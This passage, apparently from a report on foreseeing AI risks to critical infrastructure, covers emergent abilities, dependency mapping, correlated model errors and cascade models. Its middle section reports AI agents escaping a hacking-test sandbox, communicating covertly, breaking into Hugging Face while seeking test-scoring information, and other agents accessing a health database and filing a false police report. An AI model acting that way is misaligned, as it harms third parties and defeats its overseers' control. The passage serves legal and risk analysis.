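Whether a search is reasonable also depends on how predictable the technology is. In 2022 many researchers thought that language models acquired abilities suddenly as they grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones did well. Kolt, writing in the same period, compares these jumps to water freezing at a certain temperature. If abilities did appear this suddenly, tests of one model would reveal little about the next.

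Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can turn steady progress into a sudden leap. Suppose that an answer has ten parts, and that the model's errors in them are independent:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
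|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The values in the left-hand column could rise smoothly from one model to the next while those in the right-hand column stayed near zero and then rose sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the curves became smooth. OpenAI reported in the same year that it had forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Average performance on familiar kinds of tests is now the easiest of these things to forecast.

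However, the strict score is sometimes the relevant one for assessing downstream effects. A discharge letter with ten facts is only safe if all ten are right. A hospital might sensibly reject several generations of models and then adopt the next one for every letter within a month. An assessor could have predicted the model's improvement from the smooth curve, but one who looked only at what hospitals were using would have been surprised by the sudden adoption.

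Improvements after release are a second source of surprise. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), surveyed techniques such as better prompts, additional tools and further training on selected examples. Most raised test scores as much as using five times the training computation would have, and some raised them more than using twenty times would have. On suitable tasks, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. An assessor can predict that a model will improve after release and leave a margin for this in the test results, but can't easily tell which tasks will benefit most.

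New tools and access also cause surprises. The electricity operator's assistant drafts switching instructions, and a wrong draft becomes much more dangerous if the operator later lets the assistant carry the instructions out. This danger should be easy to foresee, because someone has to grant the access and can order a new assessment first. Such dangers are difficult to foresee when a model has more access than its operators realize.

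Uses that people invent are the hardest to forecast. Kolt describes how researchers adapted a machine learning model for drug discovery and designed 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. In a more ordinary case, the programming forum Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers within a week of the chatbot's release, because users were posting more plausible but wrong answers than moderators could check individually. Few people would have listed this risk in advance, but the moderators noticed the problem almost at once. For uses of this kind, watching what people do soon after release is probably more useful than listing more risks beforehand.

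### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, AI agents escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

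The state alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, deliberately removed protections from models during testing, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI's own investigation supports part of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team at the company noticed agents using the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The company conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response.

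OpenAI gives its side of the case in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says it reduces safeguards in tests of this kind to learn what a model can do and which protections it will need on release. It knew that models sometimes cheat on tasks, but most earlier cheating consisted of simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website. It also says that the people handling a security problem in early July did not know how extensively the agents were communicating. A company spokesperson quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) objected that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

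That last reply helps OpenAI less than it might seem to, because if every major lab has identified the challenge, it was presumably foreseeable, at least by the time they had done so. The reply is a better argument about reasonable care, since courts consider what others in an industry do, although a whole industry can be careless. Nonprofit groups have also sued some of the other labs. Four days before the state sued, they filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI.

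*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists what Ajeya Cotra had wrong when she joined the independent investigation, already knowing that agents had broken into Hugging Face. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. She had also expected the agents to be looking for the answers to their tests, but most were looking for information on how the tests were scored. If an expert could be this wrong about the scale and motive after the event, it would be unreasonable to blame OpenAI for not predicting them.

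The type of harm looks clearly foreseeable under the *Kinsman* reasoning, which doesn't require anyone to predict the scale or the motive. People isolate a model during hacking tests because it might otherwise hack something outside, and that is what happened. Whether OpenAI took reasonable care is less clear, and hindsight makes it harder to judge fairly, because the June alarm stands out now but may not have stood out among that month's other alarms. It would help to know how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. But two separate warnings, from a team and from a monitoring tool, are better evidence than any general prediction about AI that a reasonable search would have found the problem.

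The court may never decide whether the attack was foreseeable, because the state is not suing for negligence. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants orders to stop the alleged practices, any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it could win part of its case by proving that OpenAI misled people about its safety precautions, even if the attack was unforeseeable.

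The effects on other organisations are more troubling for assessors in other sectors. The nonprofits' complaint lists further incidents involving various developers' agents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A list of the AI that hospitals use would not have revealed the risk to that database. But a health agency could still have foreseen an attack on the database, and most defences against intruders work the same way against people and AI agents.

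### Preparing for events that nobody can specify

California's complaint also asserts that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk in a future loss of control. This may be true, but it gives a hospital no guidance. A duty to foresee everything has the same fault, because no search could satisfy it and a developer couldn't tell when it had done enough. After an accident, a court could always find some risk that the developer had left out. Companies would probably respond by listing so many hazards that the important ones would be hard to find.

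Kolt's argument may look like a call for such a duty. He wants governments to prepare for "black swans" caused by AI, using Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. His reasons are partly economic, since developers compete to release the most capable system and bear only a fraction of the losses if it harms people who never bought it. He also cites David Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control while its consequences are still unknown but hard to control once people depend on it.

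Most of what Kolt proposes doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular event. He wants governments to aim at preventing large-scale harm, use several kinds of safeguard that won't all fail together, make sure oversight can keep up as AI spreads, keep testing new forms of regulation, and give worst cases more weight when comparing costs and benefits. He also pointed out that a database existed for safety incidents in deployed AI but not for incidents during research and development. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27. A requirement to report such incidents could have alerted other companies even if no one had predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

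The principle about worst cases is harder to apply. Kolt discusses the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the policy with the best worst outcome. He follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers the rule unsuitable for most policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities to the risks. With invented figures, the hospital's options might look like this:

| Option | Normal year | Worst year |
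|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant without a backup | Saves €3 million | Loses €40 million |
| Use it and keep staff trained to work without it | Saves €2 million | Loses €5 million |
| Do not use it | No change | No change |

Maximin favours not using the assistant, however unlikely the bad years are. Kolt rejects strict precaution because it ignores the harm of going without a technology, which the table also omits. In an epidemic, a hospital without the assistant might have too few doctors to read every record, and the resulting harm might cost €10 million. With that figure in the bottom row, the second option has the least bad worst year. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the list of worst cases someone draws up. This is a good reason to prefer Kolt's milder wording, under which worst cases count for more but don't decide the matter alone.

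His case is strongest for preparations that work whatever the cause. Staff who can work without the assistant will cope with an outage, a bad update or an attack, without anyone having to predict which will happen first. For legal duties, it makes more sense to specify how developers must look for effects than which effects they must find. A regulator could require a developer to examine known incidents, follow up warnings from its own staff, ask large customers how they use the model, and repeat basic tests after each update. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice already have to write scenarios for the risks they select. If they also kept dated records of which effects they had considered and why they set some aside, a court or regulator could later judge the search by what the developer knew at the time.

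## Mapping shared suppliers and shared errors

No single organisation in the invented country knows the whole supply chain. A developer that knows only the vendors reselling its model, for example, can't ask its large customers how they use it. A dependency map combines what each organisation knows to show which suppliers an essential service relies on, what could replace them and how long that would take. Most entries are names and times, which are easier to check than probabilities. But the map can't show whether two rival models make the same mistakes, so someone has to test for that separately.

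### How to draw the map

The assessor starts with an essential service, rather than a list of AI products, and works through five steps:

1. **Service.** Name the service and estimate how long people could safely go without it.
2. **Decisions.** List every decision in the service that AI makes or informs. Record whether the AI acts alone or prepares a draft, and who checks it.
3. **Suppliers.** For each decision, trace the product, the model and its version, the cloud host, the data, the power supply and the telecommunications.
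4. **Replacements.** Record what could replace each of these, how quickly, for how long, and when anyone last tried it.
5. **Overlaps.** Compare the maps of different services and mark every supplier that appears more than once.

For the hospital's discharge letters, steps 3 and 4 might produce this table, with invented figures:

| Layer | Now | Replacement | Time to switch | How long it would last |
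|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Vendor's assistant | Staff write the letters | 2 hours | 4 days, until the backlog becomes unsafe |
| Model | Developer's model | A rival's model | 3 weeks, mostly for testing | Indefinitely |
| Cloud host | One data centre | The host's second data centre | 6 hours | Indefinitely |
| Data | Patient record system | Last night's copy | 1 hour | 1 day, until it is out of date |
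| Power | Electricity operator | Generators | 1 minute | 3 days without new fuel |
| Telecommunications | One network | A second network | 10 minutes | Indefinitely |

The gap between the first two rows is the most useful finding. If the model became unusable, the hospital would need three weeks to switch to another, but its staff could write letters by hand for only four days. The hospital could close most of this gap by testing a rival's model now.

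The assessor should also check that each replacement is separate from the system it would replace. In the Rome flood, the backup power failed along with the main supply. A second telecommunications network is little help if its cables run through the same duct as the first.

A replacement supplier may also be unable to take on everyone who needs it at once. Suppose the rival developer has spare capacity for one large customer. The bank, the hospital and the electricity operator could each truthfully write "three weeks" in their tables, but if they all lost the first model on the same day, only one of them could switch. Nobody would notice this without comparing the three maps.

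The chain of suppliers has no natural end, so the assessor needs a rule for where to stop. One option is to stop at a supplier the service could do without until a tested replacement took over. The map also goes out of date whenever the vendor changes its model, and the hospital may never hear of the change unless its contract requires the vendor to announce it.

### When a shared component fails

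On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The failure disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters on the same day, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

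Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because CrowdStrike's customers included so many organisations that other people rely on, so the supplier's market share would have been a poor guide to it. The update did not involve AI, but a faulty update to a hosted AI model could spread in the same way. A vendor could limit the damage by releasing each new version to a few customers first, and a dependency map would help it avoid putting a hospital and an electricity operator in the same early group.

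Three large cloud failures occurred within thirty days in late 2025. On 20 October, a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon database service in Virginia caused disruption for about 15 hours, including at British banks and the UK tax authority. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, put the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. This range is so wide that it mainly shows how little anyone knew about which organisations depended on which services. On 29 October, Microsoft made a faulty change to the network it uses to deliver websites and applications. The disruption lasted more than eight hours and affected Alaska Airlines and Heathrow airport, among others.

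The third failure is the most relevant to AI. On 18 November an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries their traffic. Most traffic recovered in about three hours and the rest in about six. During the outage, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both had problems. A company that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both, even though separate developers train and run them.

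In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see several large cloud outages as confirming their January 2024 warning about reliance on a few cloud companies. After a year of research on AI in US critical infrastructure, they conclude that operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with.

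They also point out that the dependence is mutual, since AI helps to manage the power grid and needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. This matters most for recovery. In the invented country, a blackout could last longer than either the cloud host or the electricity operator expects, because each depends on the other. A map that includes each supplier's own suppliers would show this, and the operator could then keep a paper plan for restoring power to the cloud host's district.

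Pendleton and colleagues want action now because changes will become more expensive as AI spreads, and because AI will gradually replace the staff who could step in. Losing those staff can also make the map outdated. The entry "Staff write the letters" is valid only while the hospital employs enough people who can write them, so someone has to recheck it every year or so.

The paper is less convincing when it contrasts a model failure at a bank, which might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with one at a utility, which might cut off power or water. The contrast is fair for a single error at a single bank. But if several banks blocked legitimate payments in the same week, some people couldn't buy food, and the utility might be unable to pay its contractors.

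### Concentration risk and correlation risk

Concentration risk arises when many organisations depend on the same supplier or infrastructure. For example, a bank and a hospital that use the same AI assistant would both lose it if its cloud host failed. Correlation risk is the risk that separately supplied AI systems make the same mistakes at the same time. Even if the bank and the hospital used rival models on different hosts, both models could misread the same date format without any supplier having an outage.

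This distinction is central to *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026. The university's announcement of the report, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that failures could spread across whole industries because AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses. Buying from several suppliers reduces concentration risk if they don't rely on the same model or host. It may not reduce correlation risk, because rival developers can use similar data, designs and assumptions.

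The researchers interviewed 50 experts between July and September 2026 and then sorted AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread. In Cueto's account, the zones are:

- limited losses that people understand and that existing insurance can in principle cover;
- losses with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once;
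- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the AI reached its decision;
- systemic risks (in the general sense) whose scale and causes hardly anyone could determine in advance.

A risk can change zones as companies adopt more AI or improve their controls. The misread dates, for example, might start in the third zone and move to the second once somebody traces them to an update.

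Thirty-six of the study's 50 experts were Zurich executives, and the company sells insurance against some of these losses. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the researchers looked for vulnerabilities and did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how much anyone stands to lose, though they are good evidence of what insurance specialists worry about. Zurich's executives had probably also discussed the subject among themselves, since six months earlier the company's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* (2026) had listed correlated failures and reliance on a few providers among the AI risks that are hardest to measure.

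Insurers have one advantage over sector agencies in that they receive claims from companies in unrelated industries. Zurich expects that shared errors could first appear as patterns in claims, complaints or lawsuits. It also suggests watching for higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions. So far this signal is weak. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers such as QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI and adding few exclusions.

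Zurich recommends that organisations map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers, set limits on what AI systems may do, and test whether they can override those systems or switch to alternatives. This is good advice for an outage but helps less with a correlated error, because an organisation would first have to notice the error, and the alternative it switched to might make the same mistake.

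### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors using existing results from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

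| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

After the researchers adjusted for other factors such as accuracy, models from the same company made matching errors more often, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly known connection that would explain this, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Company names are therefore a poor guide to which models are independent.

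These percentages don't show how often two models get the same question wrong in the first place, which matters if one is to back up the other. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been right on only about three questions. Instead, they were all right on 95 and all wrong on five.

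The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This undermines the popular remedy of asking several models and accepting the majority's answer. If their errors had been independent, the majority of the 15 models would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user had no way to tell which one.

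Some of this overlap comes from the questions. Of the five that every model missed, two had "both" or "none" as the likely trap, one required a document that the models had not received, and two were ambiguous or concerned a disputed doctrine. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, also found cases where all or nearly all the models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. But the five questions don't fully explain the result, since the majority in the Colombian experiment would have scored only about 86% without them.

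Much of the remaining overlap probably arises because some questions are harder than others. A hospital would still be exposed, because its difficult cases would be difficult for the backup as well. But these experiments used exam questions, and Manrique and colleagues gave the models no internet access or other tools. A product that looks up each patient's record may make different errors, and two products that rely on the same outdated database could share errors that their models alone would not.

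### When everyone chooses the better model

Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can lead to worse decisions overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each person it replaces. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen in hiring, the setting they studied.

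Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. One firm, chosen at random, picks first. A recruiter ranks the good applicant first 55% of the time, and a software tool does so 65% of the time. Otherwise, each is equally likely to rank that person second or third. Both firms have access to the same tool, but their recruiters judge independently.

If both firms use the tool, they hire its first and second choices, so one of them gets the good applicant 65% + 17.5% = 82.5% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm succeeds 55% of the time. When it fails, the second recruiter chooses between the two people left and picks the good one with probability

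0.55 + 0.225 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.66,

because a recruiter who ranked the good applicant second will still hire that person if the first choice has gone. The total is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.66, or about 85%.

| What the firms use | Chance that a firm with the tool hires the good applicant | Chance that a firm with a recruiter does | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recruiters | – | 42.4% each | 84.8% |
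| One of each | 49.1% | 39.1% | 88.2% |
| The tool twice | 41.3% each | – | 82.5% |

Each firm improves its own chances by using the tool, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than when they relied on recruiters. The best overall outcome requires one firm to keep its recruiter, but neither has an incentive to do so.

The loss in this example is small, and some theory suggests that this is typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether this holds in other models.

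Kim and colleagues tested the theory with real résumés and 20 language models, with mixed results. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none, although some of them may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Firms did best with the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed the similarity of their errors.

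These results offer little reassurance about infrastructure. When a job applicant is rejected, someone else gets the job, so part of one person's loss is another's gain. Nobody gains when a hospital and an electricity operator make the same mistake in the same week, and each failure can make the other worse.

### Choosing a backup that fails differently

The hospital can measure correlation risk with its own records. Suppose it runs 500 old letters through its present model and a rival model, and each makes an error in 20 of them. If the errors were independent, fewer than one letter, on average, would be wrong in both. If 12 letters are wrong in both, the rival repeats 60% of the present model's errors and offers little protection against them, although it would still help in an outage. The bank and the electricity operator can't share customer records with the hospital, but all three could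 test their models on the same made-up documents and compare results. Kim and colleagues suggest that leaderboards should track overlaps between models, which would take little extra work because leaderboards already hold the models' answers.

The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, an account of a workshop that Canada's banking regulator and its partners held in October 2025, recommends that an AI agent overseeing another run on a different underlying model. This is sensible but may not be enough. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

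Choosing a supplier mainly because it is different can also mean accepting a weaker model. In the Colombian experiment, the strongest models gave the most similar answers, so a buyer who wanted variety would have had to accept more errors every day. For something as specific as a date, the hospital would do better with a check that doesn't use a language model, such as a short program that compares each letter with the booking system. The program can have faults of its own, but there is no reason to expect it to misread the same dates as the language model.

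### Who can demand the missing information

The hospital can fill in the first row of its map from its own contracts. To identify the model and the cloud host, it has to ask the vendor, which may treat its suppliers as a trade secret. The health inspectorate can order the hospital to ask and not to sign contracts that keep these suppliers secret, but it generally has no power over the developer or the host. Financial regulators have gone further than most others in getting this information.

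The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For important functions, the register must also cover the relevant subcontractors. Together, the registers are close to a ready-made map of one sector's dependencies. European supervisors use them to decide which suppliers are critical, and can then demand documents from those suppliers, inspect them and fine them for withholding information. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank's contract with an AI developer would normally belong in the register, but supervisors oversee the developer directly only if they designate it as critical. If the bank gets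 its model through a designated cloud company, supervisors may have some information about the service but no direct authority over the company that trained the model.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then require the supplier to map the resources behind its services, test them and report serious incidents. The rules do not exclude AI developers. However, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay.

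Canada relies more on the banks, which remain responsible for the services they buy. According to OSFI, most suppliers of AI and cloud services to Canadian finance operate outside regulation, so the authorities know little about how likely a failure is or how far it would spread. The workshop's organisers asked participants what would most strengthen resilience and let them choose two answers. 52% chose a law on AI suppliers, 27% chose moving to alternative suppliers and only 4% chose mandatory incident reporting. Participants recommended the British rules as one model but were wary of forcing banks to diversify, because there are few suppliers and switching is difficult. The poll covered some 50 people, many from firms that such a law would help, so it is better read as a sign of what banks find hard to do alone.

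All three approaches assess suppliers by their importance to finance. A developer could fall just short of being critical to banks, hospitals and electricity companies when each sector is assessed separately, and still be one of the suppliers whose failure would hurt the country most. To find such a developer, the agencies would have to combine their lists.

Agencies could identify shared suppliers without compiling a complete map of the country's weak points, which would be valuable to an attacker and which companies would be reluctant to contribute to. Each agency could send a central body only the names of the suppliers and models behind its essential services, the number of services that rely on each, and the shortest time any of those services could run without it. In the invented country, this would take three short lists, all of which would name the developer.

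## Calculating how a disruption spreads between sectors

Those lists wouldn't show how much the hospital would lose if the developer's service failed, or how much of that loss would reach it through the bank. An assessor can estimate both with a method that economists first used to study trade between industries. The method assumes the first failure has happened, so the assessor needs to estimate the probability of that failure separately.

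### The inoperability input-output model

The economist Wassily Leontief's input-output tables show how much each industry buys from every other industry. Economists can use them to estimate, for example, how a fall in car sales would affect steelmakers. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (Yacov Haimes and P. Jiang, 2001) adapts the method to infrastructure failures. The model calculates "inoperability", the share of a sector's normal output that it can't deliver. A value of 0 means the sector is working as planned, and 1 means it has stopped.

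The model consists of one equation,

q = A∗q + c∗,

with these symbols:

- c∗ is a list of initial losses, one for each sector, before anything spreads.
- A∗ is a table with a row and a column for each sector. The number in the hospitals' row and the banks' column, for instance, is the share of the banks' inoperability that passes directly to hospitals.
- q is a list of each sector's total loss after the failure has spread.

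The total losses appear on both sides because each sector's loss depends partly on the losses of the sectors it relies on. Solving for q gives

q = (I − A∗)⁻¹c∗,

where I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse, which does the job of division. Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, writes the inverse as a sum:

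(I − A∗)⁻¹ = I + A∗ + A∗² + A∗³ + …

The first term represents the initial failure, the second its direct effects, and the rest the effects of those effects. The sum converges only if the terms eventually shrink, which requires every eigenvalue of A∗ to be smaller than 1 in absolute value.

### A failure of the model service

Suppose that the developer's model service loses half its capacity. With invented coefficients, banks depend on the service at 0.4, hospitals depend on it at 0.2, and hospitals depend on banks at 0.1. Every other link is zero. The losses are then:

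- model service: 50%
- banks: 0.4 × 50% = 20%
- hospitals: 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 12%

Two of the hospitals' 12 percentage points come through the banks. A health inspectorate that asked only how hospitals use AI would miss those two points.

Now let electricity depend on the model service at 0.1, since the operator plans its repairs with it, and let the model service depend on electricity at 0.5. This creates a loop, and the losses arrive in rounds:

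| Round | Model service | Electricity | Banks | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | 50% | – | – | – |
| First | – | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 2.5% | – | – | 2% |
| Third | – | 0.25% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All later rounds | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Total | 52.6% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |

The loop adds little because only 5% of the model service's loss (0.1 × 0.5) comes back to it each time. With a stronger loop, the formula can give impossible losses of more than 100%. If electricity depended on the model service at 0.6, and the model service depended completely on electricity, the model service's loss would come out as 50% ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 125%.

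### If the model service has no row

*Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors* (Haimes et al., 2005) bases its model on economic tables that the US government already publishes. This saves a great deal of work, but Sellevåg notes that it limits an assessor to the sectors in those tables. If the tables have no separate row for AI model services, the assessor cannot enter the 50% failure, and the model calculates a loss of zero for every other sector.

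If the assessor started from the banks instead and entered their 20% loss, the formula would give hospitals a loss of 2% rather than 12.6%, because it would include only the losses that reach hospitals through the banks. Entering all the direct losses by hand (5% for electricity, 20% for banks and 10% for hospitals) would give almost the right totals. But the assessor would already have to know that a single failure would affect all three sectors, which is what the calculation was supposed to show.

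Adding a row isn't enough if the coefficients still come from economic tables. These coefficients measure how much of one sector's output another sector buys, so they show how losses pass from a failed customer back to its suppliers. If the developer buys €1 million of services a year from a banking sector that sells €1 billion, the banks' coefficient is 0.001. The 0.4 in the example describes the opposite effect, the harm to banks when a supplier fails.

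Haimes and Jiang originally wanted to derive the coefficients from physical connections, but that takes an enormous amount of data for all but the simplest systems. The remaining option is to ask people who know the sectors. Sellevåg uses a scale that Roberto Setola and colleagues developed for this purpose. A coefficient of 0.02 means that losing the supplier would somewhat degrade services in one region, 0.3 means that the sector could provide only some essential services nationwide, and 0.5 means a complete stop. By this scale, 0.4 is probably far too high for a bank that uses AI only to sort suspicious payments.

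Operators usually know how losing a supplier would affect them, but find it hard to estimate how their own failure would affect others. It therefore makes sense to ask the hospital, rather than the model service's provider, how an outage of the service would affect the hospital.

### Losses over time

The basic formula gives the losses after everything has settled. A dynamic version calculates them step by step:

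q(k+1) − q(k) = K[A∗q(k) + c∗(k) − q(k)]

Here k counts the time steps, and K contains a resilience coefficient for each sector, which sets how quickly that sector adjusts or recovers. A sector that takes 30 days to recover from a complete stop to a 5% loss has a coefficient of about 0.1 per day, so it recovers roughly a tenth of its remaining loss each day.

Sellevåg applied this method to a fictitious country with thirteen sectors, disrupting one sector at a time for twelve hours. The other sectors were worst affected about 40 to 80 hours after the disruption began, long after it had ended. The ranking of sectors by the damage their failure caused also depended on the period counted. During the twelve hours, a failure in finance did slightly more total damage than one in electricity. Over the whole recovery, a failure in electricity did the most damage of the four sectors tested, and one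 in finance did the least. These results depend on assumed coefficients and on giving every sector the same recovery time, but they are a good reason to keep counting damage after the disrupted service returns.

### Substitution, repair and people's reactions

The coefficients stay the same however long or severe the disruption is. In the invented country, the hospital's staff need two hours to take over writing the discharge letters and can continue for only four days. The hospital's dependence on the model service is therefore moderate at first, then low, then high, and no single coefficient describes it well. Sellevåg recommends a separate table for each of several durations, from under two hours to more than a week. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) uses coefficients that change with the condition of each infrastructure, and applies them to linked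 power and water networks.

Large disruptions cause a similar problem because they can change how sectors depend on each other. Researchers who take their coefficients from economic tables therefore often limit the initial loss to 10%. The 50% failure in the example is far above this limit.

The model also ignores substitution. If one supplier fails, its rivals may sell more, and customers may switch to something else. Oosterhaven (2022), in *Negative IO Supply Shock Analyses*, objects that the model covers only part of the damage and none of these offsetting gains. The textbook *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) explains that computable general equilibrium models, which calculate how prices and purchases adjust across an economy, can include substitution. They are more useful for a disruption that lasts months than for one that lasts a day, when the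 hospital has little time to find another supplier.

People's reactions can ease or worsen a disruption. Customers who hear that a bank is blocking payments may all withdraw cash, which would strain the bank more than the original fault did. Engineers who distrust the model after one bad plan may keep checking everything by hand after the developer has fixed it. A∗ includes neither effect unless someone guesses its size and adds it to a coefficient.

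Assessors can also count the same damage twice. Suppose they record the losses after a real failure (50%, 20% and 12% in the version without a loop) and enter all three as initial losses. The formula then adds the knock-on effects again, giving 40% for banks and 26% for hospitals. Only losses that the other sectors didn't cause belong in c∗.

### Networks with thresholds

Many systems cope with small losses and then fail suddenly. Network models can represent this by treating each component as a node linked to others. In a simple version by the sociologist Duncan Watts, a node fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed exceeds a threshold. A hospital that relies on five services and has a threshold of 40% would keep working after losing two of them and stop after losing the third. The inoperability model would instead reduce the hospital's capacity a little with each loss.

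Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that need each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node depends on one partner in the other network. The cascade works like this:

1. Some nodes in the first network fail at random, and their partners in the second network fail with them.
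2. The failures cut other nodes off from the main connected part of their network. These nodes stop working too.
3. Their partners in the other network stop, which cuts off more nodes there.
4. The failures pass back and forth until no more nodes drop out.

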